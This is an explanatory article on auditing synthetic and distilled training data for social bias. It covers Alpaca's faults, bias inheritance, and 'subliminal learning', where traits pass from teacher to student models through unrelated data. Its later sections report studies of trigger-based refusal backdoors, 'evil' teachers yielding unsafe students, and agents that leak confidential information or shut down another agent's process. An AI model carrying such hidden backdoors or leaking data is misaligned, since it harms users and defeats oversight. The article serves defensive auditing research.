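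Stanford researchers simplified the recipe in 2023 to make Alpaca, a set of 52,000 pairs written by a newer OpenAI model. The *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned* lists ten kinds of fault found by volunteers who corrected the set, including empty answers, summaries of web pages the model could not open, and a conversion of 25 metres to 25 kilometres. The volunteers estimated that about 80% of the maths answers were wrong. None of the ten kinds of fault concerns how the answers portray groups of people.

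*Self-Instruct* found that GPT-3, when asked for sentences to check for grammar mistakes, usually wrote correct ones. *Self-Instruct* therefore had the model choose the label first for classification tasks, then write a matching input. Alpaca dropped this step, which may matter for an audit. Even with the step, an auditor should check which groups of people appear under each label, because a set could contain equal numbers of abusive and harmless comments while every abusive one is about the same group.

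In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) compared 300 Alpaca entries that the volunteers had changed or removed with similar entries from the corrected version. Three of the researchers had to agree on each error. They identified 146 faulty entries, of which 77 contained noise such as a stray "NoInput" and 14 had errors of fact or arithmetic. Because the sample came only from entries the volunteers had altered, it is weak evidence of the error rate in the rest of Alpaca. The researchers deliberately left out toxicity, which they thought needed separate work.

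They then tested automatic detectors, which flag answers that a model assigns low probability during training. On Alpaca, the best had an average precision of 55%, against 45% for random ranking. This approach seems particularly unsuitable for harmful correspondences, because a model learns to assign high probability to an error that is repeated often. The detectors did better on a collection built from templates, where one mistake often affects most of a task's examples. Ranking whole tasks by their combined scores gave an average precision of 69%, compared with 48% for single pairs. Likewise, it makes sense to judge all the pairs about a group of people together.

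### How much the trained model inherits

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write biographies of people in six professions. They then fine-tuned the same model on a mix of these and real biographies, with generated text making up between 5% and 50% of the data. The fine-tuned model was better at recognising men's professions and worse at recognising women's, whatever the type or amount of generated text. The salaries it recommended rose for both, but more for men.

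An auditor who only counted biographies would not have predicted this. When the prompt did not mention gender, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architecture, so the auditor might have expected the data to favour women. How the biographies describe people probably matters as well as how many there are of each gender, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

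The direction of the bias also depends on the model. When generated biographies replaced half its training data, GPT-4o-mini recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also shifted in women's favour. Four Qwen models shifted in men's favour, and the larger ones generally had wider salary gaps. An audit of the data can therefore flag a risk, but the student model must be tested to find out what it learned.

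When Li and colleagues repeated the process for several rounds with half real and half generated data, recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and the model eventually became worse at recognising everyone's profession.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 real biographies, then for five rounds on biographies it had written. In one version the model continued the openings of real biographies, and in the other it wrote new biographies after seeing three examples. The table gives the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing scores about 25%, and a measure of how unequally it recognised men's and women's professions (0 is equal).

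| Round | MMLU, continuations | Gender gap, continuations | MMLU, new biographies | Gender gap, new biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 15.8 | 40.6 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 15.4 | 38.8 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 15.9 | 29.2 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 20.4 | 26.9 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32.1 | 19.4 | 24.6 | 13.5 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness gets worse before general performance clearly does. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in both versions while MMLU scores hardly changed. Later rounds support it less clearly. With newly written biographies, the gap shrank again after the second round as the model lost most of its general ability, so a shrinking gap does not necessarily mean a fairer model.

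Meanwhile *perplexity*, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell in every round, from 16.1 to about 11. A developer who relied on it would have seen nothing wrong. But the team measured it on each round's own training data, so the improvement may only mean the text had become more predictable.

Bias does not always grow, however. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, used a small Gemma model to expand 50 seed instructions into 6,250 over three generations. Measured with embeddings, the share of gender-biased instructions rose from 8.0% to 10.9% when the seeds had little bias, but fell from 27.3% to 20.3% when they had a lot. The team concludes that bias in the data drifts towards the model's own level, between 11% and 13%. Three generations are too few to establish this, since the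 most biased set was still far above that range, and a count of stereotyped pronouns and occupations did not follow the same pattern. If the conclusion holds, cleaning the seeds will not be enough, because the teacher model will reintroduce its own bias.

An audit also needs comparison groups, like the control terms in the corpus search. In *Cyborg Data* (2025), a teacher model graded essays and student models learned from its grades. The more of these grades a student model trained on, the lower the marks it gave to every demographic group. An auditor who looked only at disabled pupils might have blamed a bias against them, when the teacher model was harsher overall than the human graders.

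### Which repairs worked

Kattamuri and colleagues compared three ways of changing the generated data. They scored each one by how strongly a simple classifier trained on the instructions leaned towards one gender, so lower scores are better.

| Strategy | Few biased seeds | More | Most | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.424 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.207 |
| Add gender-swapped versions | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
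| Delete stereotyped instructions | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.057 | 0.192 |
| Add neutral instructions | 0.424 | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.219 |

Adding swapped versions reduced the average by 91%, while deleting stereotyped instructions helped in one case and doubled the score in another. Adding neutral instructions did not help, so the benefit came from the balance, not from having more data. But the classifier is a weak stand-in for a language model. A dataset with a male and a female version of everything will keep the classifier close to the middle, and nobody fine-tuned an assistant on the results. The odd first row, where the most biased seeds get the best score, is another reason for caution.

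Li and colleagues did fine-tune language models, and their results are more mixed. They tried putting a warning about possible bias before each generated text, masking words that reveal a person's group, and adding a term to the training loss that pulls the embeddings of generated text towards those of real text. All three helped the model recognise women's professions, and the warning helped most overall. The extra loss term worked best for salaries and hiring, and masking was generally the weakest. None of the three worked reliably for stories about characters from different cultures. They conclude that, for subtle biases like these, developers also have to change how they generate the data.

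Swapping words mechanically can produce nonsense, such as a Christian who prays at a mosque every Friday. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) instead uses a language model to rewrite the whole text for the other group. The rewrite then goes through an independent check and human review, because instructions to avoid stereotypes do not always work.

### An audit by group

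The following procedure puts these methods together, though there seems to be no published test of the whole sequence.

1. *Extract.* Collect every pair that names a group in its instruction, input or answer. Include personal names, since *DAIQ* (2025) cites audits in which names associated with minorities led models to give different or stereotyped answers.
2. *Tabulate.* Record the role and main attributes of each person, by group. A language model can do this first, with people checking a sample. The association statistics from the corpus search then show which combinations are unusually common.
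3. *Swap.* Change only the identity term in each instruction and have the teacher answer both versions again with the same settings.
4. *Read.* Compare refusals, length, accuracy and tone, and have people read the pairs that differ most.
5. *Train.* Fine-tune the student with and without the flagged pairs.

In this invented example, a set of 50,000 pairs contains 200 stories and news items about a Muslim character and 200 about a Christian one.

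| Role (invented counts) | Muslim | Christian |
|---|---|---|
| Worker or professional | 90 | 150 |
| Relative or neighbour | 50 | 38 |
| Suspect or criminal | 60 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

Muslim characters are portrayed as criminals five times as often (95% confidence interval about 2.8 to 9). A random sample of 200 pairs, like the one in the *Self-Instruct* audit, would have only a 21% chance of including any of the 60 stories, and a reader who saw one would probably find nothing wrong with it.

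The auditor next finds that 20 of the 60 instructions ask for text about a crime, as in "Report the arrest of a Muslim man". The stereotype came from the teacher or a seed and is in the instructions themselves, so generating new responses will not remove it. The developer has to delete some of these instructions or write equivalents for other groups.

The other 180 instructions about Muslims do not mention crime, so the auditor uses all of them for the swap test, including those with harmless answers. Testing only the 40 with a criminal in the answer would exaggerate the difference, because some of those answers were bad luck. Say the new answers add a crime to 38 of the Muslim versions and 6 of the Christian ones, and 3 instructions get a crime in both. That leaves 35 with a crime only in the Muslim version and 3 with a crime only in the Christian one. *McNemar's test* compares these two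 numbers:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(35-3)^2}{35+3}\approx26.9$$

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, which indicates that the teacher's answers depend on the identity term. People still have to read the differences, because some are correct. For example, a question about religious holidays should get a different answer for each religion.

For the training test, the auditor needs the same controls as in the retraining experiment for translations, including a version with 60 random pairs removed. Li and colleagues' tests are easy to copy. In one, the model chose the best candidate for a job from eight names, one male and one female from each of four cultures, 60 times per profession. A model with no preference would pick each kind of name about one time in eight.

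A table of roles shows only the patterns that an auditor chose to count. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a more open method, in which a language model reads a set of pairs and predicts how training on them would change a model's behaviour. The prompt allows it to predict no change. A second prompt has a judge score the predictions, using the trained model's actual answers as evidence where available. An auditor could use such predictions to choose more roles and attributes to count.

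### Translated instruction sets

Developers who need instructions in another language often machine-translate an English set, and the translator's errors end up in the training pairs. In the template tests described earlier, the model probably used an offensive Kinyarwanda word in nearly half of the sentences about queer people. At that rate, using it to translate 300 pairs that mention queer people would put the insult in more than 140 of them.

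The usual checks can miss this completely because the translator works on both the instruction and the answer, so the same insult is likely to appear on both sides. A toxicity-imbalance filter would count one offensive item on each side and keep the pair, and a search that excludes matched slurs would skip it. The auditor has to compare each translated text with its English original, as if the two were a sentence pair, which is possible only if the developer kept the originals.

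Correcting the translation of an instruction set does not correct problems in the original. A corrected Kinyarwanda translation of Alpaca would still contain its wrong sums and its example of a Muslim thief on a train.

### The case for synthetic data

In some ways, generated pairs are easier to repair than mined ones. Alpaca cost less than $500 to generate, or about one cent per pair, so a developer could replace the 60 flagged stories for about 60 cents. *Self-Instruct* showed that replacing answers can work on a large scale. A better model rewrote every output, and the GPT-3 trained on the new answers did 10% better in human evaluation.

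A developer can also ask for equal numbers of doctors, neighbours and thieves from every group, whereas a crawl contains whatever people published. Saving the prompts would let the developer quickly check whether a bad role came from one seed or from the teacher.

These advantages help only if developers use them. The replacement answers need the same audit as the originals, particularly if they come from the same teacher. Even a balanced, well-documented set may not be safe. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) found that social bias can pass to a model through text that looks harmless.

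## Distilled data that carries a bias no reader can see

Reading and counting can find a bias only if it shows in the text. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student model can take on a trait of its teacher from training data that never mentions the trait, which they called *subliminal learning*. Later experiments found that social stereotypes and a willingness to accept harm to people can transfer in a similar way. A distilled dataset can therefore pass every content check and still change how a model treats a group.

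### The number experiments

In the best-known experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and have it continue lists of random numbers. Software removes everything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers then train a copy of the original model on the lists, without ever giving it the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy names owls much more often than it did before training.

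Cloud's team also trained students on numbers from a "misaligned" teacher, one that gave malicious answers. These students gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Cloud told the magazine that even the model that wrote the numbers could do no better than chance at telling which ones went with a trait.

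Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using 10,000 lists per dataset and 50 questions, each asked 100 times. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers in the best of the settings they tried with Qwen's standard prompt.

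*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out that fine-tuning on any data can shift answers to questions like these. So a fair test needs a control student trained on data from the same model without the trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) used such controls in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* and found that animal preferences passed through eight further kinds of data, including lists of names, worked maths problems and news summaries. The strength of the transfer varied a lot. In the news summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely and one for giraffes not at all.

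The original effect also depended on the teacher and student starting from the same *base model*. The preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

A hypothetical model has only two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0. Its hostility to some group is $a$, and its output on an unrelated task is $a+b$.

1. Training makes the teacher hostile by raising $a$ to 1. Its output on the unrelated task rises to 1 as well.
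2. A student with the same starting numbers trains only on the unrelated output, so it needs $a+b=1$.
3. Each training step changes $a$ and $b$ equally, because both affect the output equally. The student ends with $a=b=0.5$.

The student has picked up half the teacher's hostility from data that has nothing to do with the group. This depends on the two models sharing a starting point. If a different model computed the unrelated output as $b-a$, the same data would leave it with $b=0.5$ and $a=-0.5$, and it would become less hostile.

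The general argument has the same form. Let $d$ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ describe how the output on some unrelated input responds to small parameter changes. The trait then changes the teacher's output by $Jd$. A student that starts from the same parameters and takes one small training step of size $\eta$ towards this output changes its own parameters by $s=\eta J^{\top}Jd$, so

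$$s\cdot d=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

Whatever the input is about, the step never points away from the change that produced the trait, and it points partly towards that change whenever the trait affects the output at all.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem covers only the student's first step near the shared starting point, while real distillation takes many steps.

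Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested multi-step training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits normally. The student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student recognised 55.28% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

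At each step, the researchers also measured whether the student's update pointed in a direction that would improve digit recognition. It did in 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed that small component from every update, accuracy fell to 10.14%, though the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The component was therefore enough to transfer the skill because it persisted across steps, despite being tiny in each one.

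In similar experiments, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer required the shared start and that random noise transferred the skill better than structured images did. An auditor should therefore not assume that meaningless data is safer than meaningful data.

For language models, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, called a *steering vector*, and the student learns a similar shift. They tested 16 animals by adding each one's steering vector directly to an untrained model. Preferences transferred more strongly through numbers when the vector produced them more strongly (a correlation of 0.75), and did not transfer at all for the four animals whose vectors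 had no effect.

### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small add-on, whose size is called its *rank*. In their tests, transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also weakened or disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instruction before each conversation) differed between training and testing. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in 12.9% with an empty system prompt.

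*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* disputes the first finding. It reports that the earlier comparison used the same learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank. With a suitable rate and enough data, the trait transferred at every rank. It also transferred when the whole model was fine-tuned, but this took up to a million examples. Training for 40 rounds on 10,000 examples was less effective than training for two rounds on 25,800 distinct examples.

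The reply has the better evidence on rank because it varied both settings that the original held fixed. The finding about system prompts still stands, so an auditor who tests a student under only one system prompt may miss a trait that appears under another.

### More data makes the trait clearer

Dong and colleagues trained student models on datasets of different sizes and checked whether bias toward the teacher's preferred animal had increased more than bias toward any other animal, compared with a control. This happened for only 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000. With the small datasets, the student often became biased toward a related animal. For example, a teacher biased toward tigers could produce a student biased toward lions.

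Another test used a teacher with an "evil" persona that wrote only restricted, unrelated data. Three language-model judges rated the students' answers to 300 questions, and people rated them separately.

| Training data | Unsafe answers, model judges | Unsafe answers, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 examples | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 examples | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 examples | 33.7% | 38.0% |

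A pilot study on a small part of a dataset can greatly underestimate the effect of the full dataset. An auditor would expect the opposite from random errors, which tend to cancel out as data grows.

### Stereotypes, leaks and acceptance of harm

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* tested social stereotypes rather than a harmless preference for owls. It trained students on stories and computer code from biased teachers, after filters had removed every example that mentioned the stereotyped group, directly or indirectly. The students then answered questions such as who had probably planted a bomb. The questions did not give enough information to single out anyone, so the right answer was "unknown". The table shows the rise in a bias score that combines choosing the stereotyped group with failing to answer "unknown".

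| Stereotype | Llama, stories | Mistral, stories | OLMo, stories | Llama, code | Mistral, code | OLMo, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims are dangerous | 46.3 | 35.4 | 26.8 | 17.1 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| Poor people are lazy | 21.9 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 17.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Black people are athletic | 16.6 | 14.5 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Men are leaders | 16.0 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 18.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

These figures are probably too high, because each was taken at the point in training when the bias was greatest and compared with the untrained model rather than with a student trained on a neutral teacher's stories. The teachers were also generally misaligned, so some of the rise may reflect a broader loss of caution. The sample question for the stereotype about Black athletes is about who committed a crime, which is a different stereotype. Still, the largest effect was in the kind of defamation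 that an audit by group is meant to find, and none of the stories mentioned the group.

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested the most obvious remedy, deleting the harmful parts of the training data. The data consisted of about 1,000 records of an AI agent using software tools, and some records included actions such as shutting down another agent's process. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on one version of the data, then tested it in a scenario where it could leak confidential information.

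| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Written with harmful actions, which a model then removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful actions left in | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made no measurable difference. Dixit concludes that the harmful intent had spread through the whole record. That fits the results, but the removal also left gaps in the sequence of steps, and the harmless records came from separate runs, so the filtered and harmless records may differ in other ways. Each scenario used a single prompt, and another prompt might give quite different rates. Scores on general safety benchmarks fell by similar amounts for all the fine-tuned models, so they would not have shown which dataset was worst.

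Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, come closest to ordinary distillation. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. They had both versions answer the same science and reasoning questions, kept only the correct answers, and trained smaller models on them. They then gave the smaller models decisions in which reaching a business goal risked hurting someone.

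A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided the harmful choice 58.7% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other teacher. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. Students of both teachers improved on the questions they were supposed to learn, so a developer who checked only that skill would have been satisfied with either group.

Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to *divergence tokens*, the places where the two teachers would have written different next words. These made up about 2% of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Ignoring them during training closed 29% of the gap between the Qwen students and 59% of the gap between the Granite students, while ignoring the same number of random tokens did not help reliably. Rewriting the answers with another model did not remove the difference. Later supervised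 fine-tuning on safety examples made the students less cautious. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, made them more cautious, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the original model.

### Sampled text against full output probabilities

A student can train on text that its teacher wrote, or it can match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next word. The second method passes on much more information. If a trait raises the probability of some word from 30% to 31%, the full probabilities show the change immediately, but it would take about 8,400 samples from the same position for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

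Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two methods on two hidden properties. The first was knowledge of GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The second was a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here, the trigger made the teacher refuse to answer. The table gives averages over four students.

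| Distillation data | GPQA score | Refusals with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Numbers, as text | 29.4% | 1.1% |
| Numbers, as probabilities | 28.2% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary answers, as text | 31.1% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary answers, as probabilities | 31.1% | 57.5% |

The backdoor needed the probabilities and reached 85.5% in one student. The knowledge passed through both the probabilities and the numbers, but a control on the smallest student weakens the evidence for the numbers. Numbers from a teacher that had never seen GPQA raised the student's score by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 for numbers from the teacher that had, a difference of three questions.

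*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), written partly by members of the original team, found a similar contrast. The teacher model had learned an arbitrary mathematical function that no model could know in advance. When a student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text, its answers explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs. A student trained on the text itself learned the right answer format, but its answers explained none of the variation.

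Text alone was enough to improve a skill that the student already partly had. After training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions, a student counted letters correctly 44.1% of the time, up from 27.3%. A second setup reached 59.8%. A control student scored 26.6%.

In another of their tests, which has an obvious parallel with bias, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0.0% of those with men's. So training on data that contains neither names nor French can lead a student to treat one group differently. This also worked when the student trained on sampled text rather than probabilities, but that version used 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

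Training on text alone therefore gives some protection against conditional behaviours, but the protection weakens as the dataset grows. A third channel is the teacher's scores, which can pass on a bias without any text from the teacher. When Tang and Yen's student models wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them, the harm-accepting teacher still made them less cautious (28.4% against 35.8% for the Qwen student). Kim and Choi (2026) also found, in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, that a trait can pass through a judge model's scores.

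### Conflicting results on unlike models

Many developers distil from another company's model, so it matters whether a trait can pass between different base models. The results appear to conflict, but the experiments used different data.

| Experiment | Data from the teacher | Result with a different base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | Numbers | The owl preference did not transfer |
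| Blank and colleagues | Numbers | OLMo's steering vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict |
| Dong and colleagues | Restricted, unrelated data | Noisier transfer, visible after subtracting a control |
| Kim and Choi | A judge's scores | No transfer detected |
| Tang and Yen | Correct answers in ordinary language | Clear transfer from Qwen3-32B, weaker from a Mistral teacher |

Blank and colleagues explain this by suggesting that a steering vector affects a model's output in two ways. Some effects are specific to that model, such as a slight preference for certain numbers, and have no meaning to a model with different internals. Others involve meaning, such as a colder tone, and any model that understands the language can learn them. Bare numbers carry mostly the first kind, while ordinary sentences carry both.

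On this view, transfer between different models through ordinary text may differ from what happened in the owl experiment. The text would contain faint evidence of the trait that filters and readers miss. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised a similar objection to the original study, suspecting that the filters had left related references in the data. That seems unlikely for three-digit numbers but quite possible for stories. The distinction matters little in practice to an auditor if no available filter can find the evidence.

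Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that ordinary instruction data carried traits from one model family to another. No data-level defence they tested consistently stopped the transfer, but audits of the trained models sometimes detected it.

Repeated distillation does not seem to make hidden traits grow without limit. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through successive generations of models and found that they usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

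### What an auditor can do

#### Record and test the teacher

The provenance record should include the unfiltered data as well as the teacher's prompt. In Dixit's experiment, two datasets contained no harmful actions, yet one led to leaks much more often than the other. A record of how each dataset began would have warned an auditor who found nothing wrong when reading them. Nobody has measured how often such records help auditors find a hidden trait.

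Testing the teacher is the most direct check, and it works if the test measures the right trait. Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of decisions, against 50.6% for the original model. But its results on two standard tests of compliance with harmful requests did not change significantly, so a developer who ran only those would have approved it. To check for bias against groups, the auditor can run the same template and swap tests on the teacher as on any other model, using the prompt that generated the data. Testing the teacher is impossible if it is no longer available, and it cannot reveal a trait that nobody thought to test.

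#### Train a student and a control

Training a student model on the data shows its effects, even when reading the data doesn't reveal them. The auditor trains one student on the suspect data and another on data the same teacher generated from the same inputs, but without the suspect prompt or fine-tuning. Both datasets need the same filters and number of examples, and both students need the same training settings. If no clean version of the teacher exists, its base model is the next best source of comparison data.

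If the control rate is 2.0%, as in Dong and colleagues' test, an auditor needs about 120 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10.7%, and about 1,140 for a rise to 4%. These figures assume independent answers and ignore differences between training runs, so the auditor should train several student models of each kind.

A clean result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, for several reasons:

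- *Too little data.* With 1,000 examples, Dong and colleagues' students clearly showed the right animal in only 2 of 16 cases.
- *Too small a student.* In Mansurov and colleagues' test with probabilities, the refusal backdoor reached 69% in a student as large as the teacher but 19% in a smaller one from the same family.
- *The wrong base model.* A student with a different base may ignore a signal that the developer's own model would learn.
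- *Too narrow a test.* *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that preferences for similar colours transfer in clusters, so the student may show a neighbouring trait instead.
- *Sampled answers only.* In one run described in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, the student never named the teacher's animal for the first thousand steps, although its probability was rising the whole time.

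The last problem is easy to solve when the auditor can read the model's probabilities. The auditor can compare how likely each student is to call a Muslim character a "thief", rather than wait for the word to appear in the student's output.

The published tests used datasets of up to a few million examples and mostly small models, and the researchers already knew which trait to look for. There seems to be no published test of whether training a student can reveal an unknown bias in a commercial distillation dataset. None of the experiments described here involved translation, so it is unclear whether a student would pick up a teacher's slur from translations that never mention the group it targets.

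#### Use a different base model

Using a student with a different base model stopped the owl preference from transferring and prevented detectable transfer from Kim and Choi's judges. It did not protect Tang and Yen's students, whose harm avoidance varied with the choice of teacher by up to 28 percentage points. It is a reasonable precaution for numbers and similarly restricted data, but a developer should not rely on it for stories, explanations or instructions.

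#### Look inside the model

An auditor who suspects a particular trait can measure whether training moved the student's activations in the same direction as the teacher's. Blank and colleagues found that this similarity rose steadily during training, while it stayed near 0.1 for control students. The comparison requires access to both models' activations, and the researchers derived the steering vectors from models they had prompted themselves.

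Egan and colleagues developed a method that does not require knowing the trait. One teacher generates several kinds of data, and a separate student trains on each kind. The skills that the students learn differ between tasks, but the hidden trait should change all of them in much the same way. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the students' parameters and $S$ measures how the changes vary between students, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

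$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

This roughly divides each direction's average by its variance, so a small but consistent change can score higher than a large but variable one. For example, a trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100, while a skill with an average of 5 and a variance of 25 scores 0.2.

The auditor then exaggerates the change in that direction and reads the model's answers. In the experiments, models began to mention the hidden animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Removing the right amount of the change suppressed the preference for the animal with almost no loss in task performance.

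This method is the most promising for a bias that nobody suspects, but Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences, in one seven-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA. Each test combined students trained on nine kinds of data, all generated by a teacher with the same prompt, and few auditors will have that many suitable datasets. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so a person still has to interpret the result. It may miss a bias that appears only in complaints or only for one group, because it relies on the trait affecting every dataset in the same way.
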